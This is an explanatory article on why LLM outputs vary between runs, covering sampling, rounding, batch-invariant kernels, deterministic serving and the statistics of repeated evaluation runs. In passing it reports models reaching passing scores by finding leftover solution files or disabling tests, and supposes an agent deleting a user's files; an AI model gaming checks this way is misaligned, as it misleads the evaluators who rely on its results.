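# Nondeterminism in large language models and the reliability of evaluations

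## What a run is and what it can be asked to show

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It may produce different continuations of the same prompt, which researchers call nondeterminism. This matters most for evaluations, the tests that developers, governments and academics use to try to find out what a model can do and whether it is safe to release. If the outcome varies, a single attempt is one draw from a distribution. Whether that draw supports a claim depends on the claim and on how the draw was produced.

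### How a model produces text

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end.

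Suppose a model is given the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and the next token is "Canberra" with probability 0.6, "Sydney" with 0.3 and "Melbourne" with 0.1. In a hundred runs, about sixty of the answers will be right. The model and its probabilities are the same in every run, so the answers differ only because of the random draw.

A setting called temperature spreads or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. For a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In the example this gives, after rounding:

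| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Two related settings exclude unlikely tokens. The top_k setting keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

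The random draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, a routine that produces a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed. If the three tokens are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with "Canberra" covering 0 to 0.6 and "Sydney" covering 0.6 to 0.9, a draw of 0.72 selects "Sydney". The same seed gives the same draws, and these produce the same text if the probabilities are also exactly the same.

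The probabilities a model computes often differ between reruns of the same prompt. Graphics chips round their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which depends on what else the chip is processing. If the random draw is 0.5999 and the probability of "Canberra" slips from 0.6 to 0.5998, the answer becomes "Sydney", and every later token follows from a different text. Temperature zero and a fixed seed don't guarantee identical output, though evaluators commonly assume they do. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which outputs still differed under those settings. It also reports measurements on four smaller models, in which a token's probability shifted noticeably between reruns when it lay between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when it was close to 0 or 1. Microsoft lets customers of its cloud service set a seed, but promises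 only a best effort and warns that identical requests can still get different responses, generally more so when the customer allows longer outputs.

A more serious problem with using greedy decoding to reduce noise is that it changes the behavior being tested. In the example, it raises the score on the question from 60% to 100%. On a question where the right token has probability 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6, it lowers the score from 40% to zero. These changes don't necessarily cancel out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true/false test where the probability of a right answer is spread evenly from one third to 1 across questions. The expected score is two thirds at temperature 1 and three quarters at temperature 0. He advises leaving the temperature alone unless the aim is to study the model at the new temperature.

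Users can no longer choose the sampling settings for some models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, lists temperature, top_p and top_k in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* as settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. That model launched on April 16, 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* page. The evidence for OpenAI's models is weaker because it comes from users on the company's forum. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one user posted an error message indicating that a small GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, another reported that OpenAI had marked the seed as obsolete in one interface and left it out of a newer one. An evaluator who can set neither the temperature nor the seed has to accept the variation between runs and measure it.

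### Runs, agents and success probabilities

Many current evaluations test agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code executor. The model writes a request, such as a command to run. The surrounding software, called the scaffold or harness, executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop may run for hundreds of steps, each made of many sampled tokens.

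Small differences can grow in such a loop. An agent that happens to open a different file at step three has different text to work from at step four. Mistakes also compound. If a task needs twenty correct steps in a row and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.94, independently of the others, it completes the task 29% of the time.

A run is one complete attempt by a model or agent at one task, from prompt to scored result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls this a trial and distinguishes its transcript, the full record of outputs and tool calls, from its outcome, the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader, which may be code, a person or another LLM, scores one or both. An LLM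 grader's verdicts can also vary from run to run.

The success probability is the chance that a given system succeeds at a given task in one run. The "system" has to include everything that affects the result. Anthropic notes that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. The company that hosts the model is also part of the system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) that different hosts may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

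Even with all of this fixed, one success probability per task is a simplification. According to Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), repeated evaluations often vary more than a constant probability would predict, especially with agents. It is still the right place to start, because the usual alternative, one average over all tasks, hides more. Consider two agents that each score 30% on a benchmark of a hundred tasks. One always solves the same thirty tasks and always fails the rest. The other has a 30% chance on every task. A single pass through the benchmark gives both about the same score, so only reruns can tell them apart. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that this difference matters in practice, because developers can target a fixed set of failures but can't do much about failures that occur on different tasks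 each time.

### Two senses of reproducibility

An evaluation can be reproducible in two senses. It is bitwise reproducible if a rerun gives the same output, character for character, and statistically reproducible if a repeated study gives the same rates within its stated error.

A study can be exactly repeatable without estimating the success rate accurately, and vice versa. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time. If researchers fix the seed and the arithmetic, a hundred runs produce a hundred copies of one transcript. If that transcript is a success, the score is 100 out of 100. A rerun would reproduce that score exactly, but the score is a bad estimate of the agent's success rate because the study contains only one independent draw. If the seed varies instead, a thousand runs may produce no two matching transcripts, but each repetition of the study will find roughly three hundred successes.

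Bitwise reproducibility is useful for finding bugs and for letting an outsider check that a reported transcript is real, but it does little for comparing models. Wang (2025) observes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that fixing the seed works only on the exact same model. With a different model, the same random numbers correspond to different tokens.

### Five claims and one agent

How much evidence a run provides depends on the claim it is used to support. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of fixing a bug in a program, but the evaluator doesn't know this. They see one run, which either succeeded or failed, and might use it to support any of five claims.

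1. The agent can do this at least once. A success proves it, provided that the success is genuine. A failure is nearly worthless as evidence against it, since 70% of this agent's runs fail. Even five failures in a row happen 17% of the time.
2. The agent does this at some particular rate. Taken at face value, a success suggests 100% and a failure suggests 0%, and both are far off. An agent with a success probability of 5% would also produce a success in one run out of twenty, so the success rules out very little. The failure rules out only an agent that never fails.
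3. The agent does this more often than another system. A success or failure of one agent says nothing here without a run of the other. Let the rival have a success probability of 20% and give each of them one run. In 62% of such contests both succeed or both fail. The better agent wins 24% of them and the worse agent wins 14%.
4. A given input caused the behaviour. Say that the prompt contained a hint and the run succeeded. The agent may well have succeeded without the hint, and a failure with the hint doesn't show that the hint was useless. Adding one run without the hint barely helps: if the hint has no effect whatever, a success with it and a failure without it will still occur together 21% of the time.
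5. The agent does not do this. A success refutes the claim outright. A failure fits the claim, and it is also the most likely result from an agent that does the thing in three runs out of ten.

A single success shows that a behaviour is possible and refutes the claim that it never happens, but a single failure establishes almost nothing. Measuring rates, making comparisons, and showing that an input changes how often a behaviour occurs all require repeated runs. A causal claim about one particular run, such as that the agent would have failed without a hint, also requires a causal model, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the hint.

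The proviso about genuine successes matters because models sometimes reach a passing score by finding a solution file left in the test environment, or by disabling the tests. Grading can also count a good result as a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. Someone had to look at what the agent did, not just the score, to detect either kind of error.

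People also easily mistake evidence that an agent can do a task for evidence that it does so reliably. Princeton University researchers write that a single success may reflect luck, and that even an agent with a 70% success rate on a task does not reliably succeed at it. The two claims suit different purposes. For a new product, Anthropic suggests starting with tasks that the agent mostly fails, to find out whether it can do them at all. Once the agent passes most of them, the same tasks become a check that it still passes every time. The purposes differ even more in safety work. A single success at a dangerous task may be all an evaluator needs to raise an alarm, whereas a developer who wants to say that the model doesn't do it has the hardest of the five claims to defend.

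More runs help with that last claim, though slowly. An agent with a 1% chance of success will fail a hundred runs in a row 37% of the time. More runs don't help if the test itself is faulty. Anthropic says that when frontier models fail a task in all of many trials, the task is most often broken. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reads transcripts partly to find bugs that can stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise solve. Weak prompts and default settings can also hide a capability. A claim that a model does not do something is therefore always a claim about the conditions tested, and readers should want to know what those were.

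### Evaluations as experiments

These ideas would be familiar to an experimental psychologist, but for a while they had little influence on how people tested language models. Papers printed the top score in bold, often without checking whether chance could explain the lead, a custom Miller described as "highest number is best". He argued that evaluations are experiments and that the field had largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing them. Exceptions included Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, which gave confidence intervals.

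Older technology may be part of the explanation. Wang notes that earlier machine-learning systems such as classifiers typically had one best prediction for each input, so the noise from asking again was of no interest. In most other sciences, researchers can't repeat a measurement afresh, because a person can't forget having seen a question and a doctor can't undo a treatment. An LLM can answer the same question afresh any number of times.

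More statistical advice has been published since. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warned that the standard way of computing error bars fails on small benchmarks. AISI built a statistical framework for evaluations that treats model outputs as random. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked evaluators to state their statistical assumptions openly. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guidance, also distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, since anyone reporting a rate has to specify which of these they mean. By July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was recommending several runs per test item.

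Evaluation practice lags behind the advice. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), says that evaluation pipelines often treat LLMs as deterministic functions although they are stochastic systems. The post traces the variation to sampling, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure. It argues that the tools for dealing with this variation already exist but are unevenly adopted, so it proposes no new methods. Most papers on agents still report a score from one run per task, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which found that such a score can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run researchers report.

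## Where the variation comes from and what deterministic inference fixes

Two runs of the same test can differ because of sampling, rounding, other requests on the server, the number format and hardware, changes to the model, an agent's tools, or the scorer. Only the sampling is deliberate. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish this intentional randomness from implementation randomness, which remains at temperature zero. Developers often want the intentional kind. For example, self-consistency, a method for maths problems, samples several lines of reasoning and takes the most common answer, so it needs them to differ. Implementation randomness has no such use and is harder to turn off.

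### Rounding and the order of addition

A model computes the score of each possible token by adding up thousands of products. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which they add. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. The hardware has to round anything in between to one or the other. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

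- Starting with the small numbers, 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just over halfway to 1.0078 and rounds up to it.
- Starting with 1, the first sum is 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds to 1 again.

Longer sums can produce more different totals when the order of addition changes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines post by Horace He, describes shuffling a list of eight numbers ten thousand times and adding them up after each shuffle. The exact sum is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals.

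### Why the order changes

Rounding alone doesn't make reruns differ, because the same additions in the same order produce the same errors. The order also has to change, and the usual explanation for that was concurrency. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a sum among many cores that work at the same time. If it added each core's result as it arrived, the order of the additions would depend on the order in which the cores finished. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Willison (2025) wrote in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that he had believed it "like many others".

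Thinking Machines rejected the explanation that parallel cores and rounding cause the variation after a simple test. Multiplying the same two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave bit-for-bit identical results, even though the GPU used many cores and rounded its sums. Adding numbers in order of arrival requires a special instruction, the atomic add, which the computation that produces a token usually doesn't use. Modern software either gives each core a whole sum or splits the sum and combines the parts in a fixed order. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore return exactly the same outputs.

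To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on traffic that no single user controls. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. When there are many requests, each core can compute a whole sum. Doing this with only a few requests would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding and eventually the token probabilities. Other users' traffic can therefore interfere with an experiment. The effect isn't specific to GPUs, since ordinary processors also serve requests in batches.

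A batch-invariant kernel always adds up the numbers for a given request in the same order, whatever the batch size. Three operations in a typical LLM involve sums and need such a kernel. For two of them, normalisation and matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to divide the work the same way for every batch size, even though this sometimes leaves some cores idle. The third, attention, combines information from all the earlier tokens, and is too slow on long texts unless the kernel splits the sum. A standard kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 when the GPU has spare cores, and into fewer parts when it doesn't. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts at, say, 256 tokens, so it always uses three parts of 256 and one of 232, however busy the GPU is.

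To test the kernels, Thinking Machines gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. Without batch-invariant kernels, the model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the texts agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. Although the test covered only one prompt and one model, this is strong evidence that batching had caused the variation.

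The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The improved version took about 61.5% longer than the standard software, which means throughput fell by 38%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) incorrectly gives the 61.5% as the loss of throughput.

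### How a rounding error changes an answer

At temperature zero, a tiny change in probability changes the model's choice of token only if the two most likely tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

One such flip is usually enough to change the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a server handling several at once. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs differed again almost immediately, because the model was now continuing two different texts.

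Fu and colleagues measured the shifts in probability directly. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, on three kinds of Nvidia GPU and on Huawei's Ascend 910 chip. They batched each of ten exam questions with other questions and used 50 runs to estimate the variation. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, but about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The results were similar for all the models and chips. They were also similar for four versions of Google's Gemma 3 model, even though the largest was over forty times the size of the smallest.

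The size of the shift did depend on the probability itself, as the first section mentioned, and the reason is mathematical. A model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If there are only two candidates, with logits a and b, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If rounding changes the difference between the logits by a small amount d, then p changes by about p(1 − p)d. That is 0.25d when p is 0.5, but only 0.01d when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Fu and colleagues found that rounding disturbed the logits by similar amounts everywhere, so only tokens with likely alternatives were at risk. They suggest that evaluators could use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how vulnerable a response is.

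The evidence on batch size conflicts. Fu and colleagues found that larger batches made the probabilities vary more, while Yuan and colleagues found that smaller batches did. The two groups measured slightly different things. Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch on a single GPU, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared setups with different numbers of GPUs. Each group suggested an explanation for its own result, but neither tested it.

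### Number formats and hardware

A format that keeps more digits makes rounding errors smaller, so they change fewer tokens. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero in BF16 and two more precise formats, FP16 and FP32. They ran each model on twelve setups, which combined two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows their results for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the 30 competition problems of the AIME'24 maths test.

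| Format | Binary digits in the fraction | Standard deviation of accuracy across setups | Average standard deviation of response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

On a test this small, nine points is fewer than three problems. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about one point. The texts were much less stable than the scores. For over 90% of the 500 problems, at least two setups produced different texts in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Reasoning models were more affected than ordinary ones. They write much longer answers, and their two most likely next tokens are often nearly equal in probability.

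FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and responses diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

More precise arithmetic and batch-invariant kernels solve different problems. FP32 shrinks rounding errors but doesn't fix the order of the additions, so flips become rare but are still possible. It also reduces the differences between results from laboratories with different GPUs. Batch-invariant kernels eliminate the effect of the batch, but a different GPU or software version can still change the result.

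### Changes that average scores hide

A model's score can stay stable while many of its individual responses change. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. It scored 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0%, a net difference of four problems between the lowest and highest scores. But the text of its response changed on 790 problems, and its final answer changed on 33.

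Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, make the same point about diffusion language models, which start with a masked text and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The researchers tested LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 while changing the number format, the GPU, the batch size and several generation settings. On one multiple-choice question about ocean winds, LLaDA chose D in an 8-bit format and C in BF16 and FP16. The right answer was A, so all three formats got the same score on the question even though the model's answer had changed.

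Their main comparison is weaker evidence than this example. On one set of questions, accuracy varied between number formats with a standard deviation of 0.0006, while the "sample-level" standard deviation was 0.438. But they computed the second figure across the questions within one configuration, so it mostly reflects the model getting some questions right and others wrong. A perfectly repeatable model with the same 73% accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.44. Their flip rate, the share of configurations in which the model's answer to a question differs from its most common one, is better evidence. They report substantial flip rates when they changed the batch size and other settings, even though accuracy stayed almost constant.

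Some of the variation comes from design choices rather than noise. The number of steps in which a diffusion model fills in its text is one such choice, like temperature, and changing it had large effects on the programming scores. Evaluators should report such settings and keep them fixed rather than average over them.

### Model updates, tools and scorers

Even with perfect arithmetic, an evaluator can't reproduce a result if the provider has changed the model. Joshi and colleagues note that cloud providers may silently put a new version behind an old name. OpenAI has offered a partial remedy, a "system fingerprint" that accompanies a response. Recording it helps evaluators notice whether the underlying system changed between two sets of runs. Unlike random noise, an update can shift every later run in the same direction, and extra runs won't average out that shift.

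Agents have further sources of variation because they read what their tools return. A search engine may rank pages differently from one day to the next, a command may time out on a busy machine, and a program may print the current time. Deterministic inference guarantees the same output only for the same input, so one changed character in a tool's response can change what the agent does next. To reproduce such a run exactly, an evaluator also has to freeze the environment or replay recorded tool responses.

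The scorer can vary too. If it is another LLM, deterministic inference will make it give the same verdict on the same transcript, though that verdict may be wrong. If it is a set of software tests, some may depend on timing and pass only some of the time.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes. Soon after the Thinking Machines post, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's mode, which builds on the post's kernels. Evaluators can turn these modes on only when they run the model on their own server, and if they use a company's hosted model, they depend on what the company provides.

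The modes can be slow. Gond and colleagues measured SGLang at 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests. If just one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant kernels. Several groups have looked for cheaper methods:

- LLM-42 generates text with the fast kernels and then checks it in blocks, using a fixed order of addition. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back and continues from the last one that did. Only requests that need determinism pay for the checking, and more than half of them finish without having to go back at all.
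- CoRun pads batches to a standard shape. Most ordinary kernels always give a token the same result in a batch of a given shape, so there is little need for special ones. *BlockLock* (2026) also keeps the standard kernels and fixes the size and layout of the batch.
- Detent starts from the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The trouble is that the software uses the batch to decide which kernel to run, so Detent fixes the few values on which that decision depends.

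Xin and colleagues report that Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. Some of the worst results for those modes came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Each system's developers also ran the comparisons, and the slowdown depends heavily on the model and traffic, so none of these figures is a general estimate of how much determinism slows inference.

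Deterministic modes don't always make inference deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define inference as deterministic if two runs with the same configuration, prompt and initial state of the random number generator produce bitwise identical logits at every position that both runs reach. They tested vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, the size of the chunks in which the server processes a prompt, and its reuse of stored results. They also compared the logits computed as the model generated text with those computed when the same text was supplied as a prompt.

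With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison. SGLang's passed them all with one attention kernel, but with another it matched on only 3 of 384 comparisons between generated and supplied text. With Gemma3-4B, both modes failed some comparisons of every kind, whichever attention kernel they used. A difference in logits doesn't always change the text, and the researchers caution that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug for the intended use. But an evaluator who needs exact replay should test the deterministic mode on their own model and setup. Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, that passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models and has a machine-checked proof, but it is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

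Determinism also matters for training. In reinforcement learning, one program runs the model to generate answers, and another adjusts the model according to how good they were. If the two programs round differently, they compute different probabilities for the same tokens. In Thinking Machines' experiment, performance collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly both when the probabilities matched to the last bit and when the researchers applied a statistical correction for the mismatch.

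### What a fixed seed provides

At temperature zero, a seed has no effect because there are no random draws. At higher temperatures, rounding on an ordinary server can still change the output despite a fixed seed. The risk grows with the length of the text, so seeds are least reliable for long runs, which are the most expensive to repeat. Suppose rounding moves the boundary between two tokens by an average of 0.0001. Each draw then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in the gap and selecting a different token. The chance of this happening at least once is about 1% in a response of 100 tokens and 63% in an agent's transcript of 10,000 tokens.

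With deterministic serving, a fixed seed can make sampled responses reproducible. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 responses at temperature 1 while changing the other requests in the batch, and Detent reproduced every one exactly. SGLang's deterministic mode also reproduced seeded responses when all the requests in the batch used plain temperature sampling, but the outputs changed in all 20 tests where another request used greedy decoding or top_p.

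A replayed run is still only one draw, so an evaluator who wants a success rate needs many different seeds. If they record the seeds, they can also replay any of the runs later. (Using the same seeds to compare two different models is a separate technique, with assumptions of its own.)

Seeds can also make measurements of noise hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues repeated some of their tests at a temperature of 0.7 and compared average scores across six setups. They conclude that low precision adds variance beyond the intended randomness, and that studies in BF16 may need substantially more runs. In FP32, however, one model got exactly the same average on AIME'24 in all six setups, which would be very unlikely unless every setup used the same seeds. If so, rounding in BF16 may just have undone the effect of fixing the seeds, because once rounding changes a token, the rest of the run is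 in effect a new draw. An evaluator who uses fresh seeds anyway would then not necessarily need more runs in BF16. For one of the reasoning models, with 64 runs per problem, the scores varied more in FP32 than in BF16, which the researchers attribute to the small size of the test.

### The argument over determinism

Joshi and colleagues object to making determinism a goal. In their view, an LLM represents a distribution of possible responses, and reducing it to one response per prompt hides what evaluators most need to know. They report that a single deterministic response makes models look more reliable than they are, because the same models often fail when someone rephrases the prompt. It can also understate a model's abilities, since an ability that appears in some sampled responses may never appear in the most probable one. Similarly, a rare but dangerous response may appear only after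 many samples. They add that determinism helps attackers, because an exploit that works once will then work every time.

Most of these are objections to greedy decoding, or to testing each prompt only once, rather than to deterministic arithmetic. An evaluator can run a batch-invariant server at temperature 1 with a thousand seeds and observe the full range of responses. The objection about attackers applies at temperature zero, or if the attacker can choose the seed, but a provider can avoid it by choosing a new seed for each request.

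Joshi and colleagues propose two other goals. The first is to keep the distribution of outputs the same across seeds, hardware and batches, which amounts to the statistical reproducibility described in the first section. The second is to keep the meaning the same even if the wording changes. They accept that bitwise reproducibility is "extremely valuable" for debugging, checking that a new software version hasn't broken anything, and some scientific audits.

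Those exceptions cover much of what evaluators would want determinism for. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files in one run out of 500, and its developers want to know what led to the deletion. If they saved the seed and the tool responses, and served the model deterministically, they can replay the run, stop just before the deletion and examine the model's internal computations. If they saved only a transcript, they could feed it back into the model and get nearly the same probabilities, which may be enough for many purposes. But if the fault lies in the serving software and appears only with certain batches, an approximate replay may not reproduce it.

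Exact replay is more clearly useful for an audit. An outsider can check whether a reported transcript came from a particular model by rerunning the model and comparing every token. On an ordinary server, an honest developer's transcript might fail this check because of rounding, so the auditor would have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. Deterministic serving removes that problem if the auditor has access to the model and can reproduce the developer's setup, which for Detent means the same hardware, software version and fixed values.

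## The statistics of repeated runs

An evaluator who allows runs to vary has to calculate how much that variation affects the score. The calculation is short and also shows when extra runs would waste money.

### The variance of a mean score

Suppose an evaluator runs each of a test's n tasks K times, scoring a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If the agent solves a task with probability p, the expected score of a run on that task is p. A success is 1 − p above this expectation, and a failure is p below it. The variance, or average squared distance from the expectation, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). It is largest, at 0.25, on a task that the agent solves half the time, and zero on a task that it always or never solves.

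Averaging K independent runs divides this variance by K. Averaging over n tasks then gives the whole score a variance of

(average of p(1 − p)) / (K × n).

This is the rerun variance, and it is the only random error in a claim about those n tasks. But the tasks often stand for a wider class, such as all the bugs an agent might meet in a certain kind of software. Another sample of n tasks could have been easier or harder. This contributes the task variance, which is the variance of p from one task to another, and the two parts add up:

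variance of the score = (task variance + average of p(1 − p) / K) / n.

The standard error is the square root of this variance. More tasks reduce both parts, but more runs reduce only the second.

For example, suppose a test has 200 tasks, and an agent always solves 80 of them, never solves 60, and solves each of the other 60 half the time. Its expected score is 55%. The average of p(1 − p) is 60 × 0.25 / 200 = 0.075, and the variance of p across tasks is 0.1725.

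| Runs per task | Standard error for these 200 tasks | Standard error for the wider class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 1.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 3.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.9 points |

Running each task five times cuts the error for the fixed test by more than half but barely changes the error for the wider class. If the evaluator had used the same thousand runs on a thousand different tasks, the error for the wider class would have been 1.6 points.

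A single pass through the test can't separate the two parts. With one run per task, they always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the expected score, here 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Evaluators need at least two runs per task to estimate the rerun variance, and they have to correct for the small number of runs. If p is 0.5, two runs agree half the time, and when they do, the task looks perfectly predictable. Multiplying the observed p(1 − p) by K/(K − 1) removes this bias on average.

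Results on individual tasks also give a much better estimate of rerun variance than the spread of a few overall scores does. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five runs each, the estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

### Which error to report

A developer checking whether an update broke an agent on these 200 tasks should use the smaller error, but a customer who wants to know how the agent will do on similar tasks of their own needs the larger one. NIST calls accuracy on the fixed set of tasks "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across similar tasks "generalized accuracy." NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit statistical models, which can also estimate how difficult each question is.

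Wang argues that the smaller error is rarely the right one, except for tests whose particular questions matter in themselves, such as a driving test with published questions or a set of famous unsolved problems. He criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing their confidence intervals on rerun variance alone. Using the larger error means treating the tasks as a random sample from the wider class. Benchmark developers seldom draw tasks that way, so the true uncertainty about the agent's performance on other tasks in that class may be greater.

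An evaluator with five runs on each of 200 tasks may make the common mistake of pooling them as a thousand independent results. In the example, this gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which is nearly twice the right figure for the fixed test and about half the right figure for the wider class. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same pattern in real data. Pooled intervals were typically about twice the correct width for the fixed test and half the correct width for new problems.

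In 2024, Miller applied this decomposition, already standard in older fields, to language-model evaluations. He recommends reporting the standard error and number of questions with every score. When questions are run repeatedly, the evaluator should average the results for each question, then compute the standard error from those averages. According to Anthropic, the open-source evaluation framework Inspect does this when a user asks for several runs.

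### How much repetition can buy

Miller also recommends increasing K until the rerun variance divided by K is much smaller than the task variance. In his example, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the rerun variance, which is the average of p(1 − p), is 1/6 and the task variance is 1/12. Compared with one run, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

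For some tests, evaluators can get the full reduction in variance that repeated runs offer without rerunning the test. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, they can use the probability of the right token as the score. This doesn't work if the model reasons before answering, since the probability then depends on the reasoning it happened to produce.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated runs. It can change the expected score, as the first section described, and Miller shows that it can increase the error even when the expected score stays the same. If the success probabilities on a true/false test are spread evenly from 0 to 1, greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and every probability below it into 0. This removes the rerun variance but triples the task variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for one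 run at the original temperature, but extra runs can no longer reduce it.

Real benchmarks may offer much less room for improvement than Miller's example. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews. They ran every model five times on each problem with each of two prompts, and the site's own judge scored the programs. They then calculated a ceiling for each model, the largest factor by which repetition could reduce the variance of its score:

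ceiling = 1 + (average of p(1 − p)) / task variance.

With two models excluded for inconsistent settings, the median ceiling on variance reduction was a factor of 1.34. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. Gemini 3 Flash's interval would narrow the most, by 23%, compared with 42% in Miller's example. The reductions are smaller than in Miller's example because few of the LeetCode problems had uncertain outcomes for any given model. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

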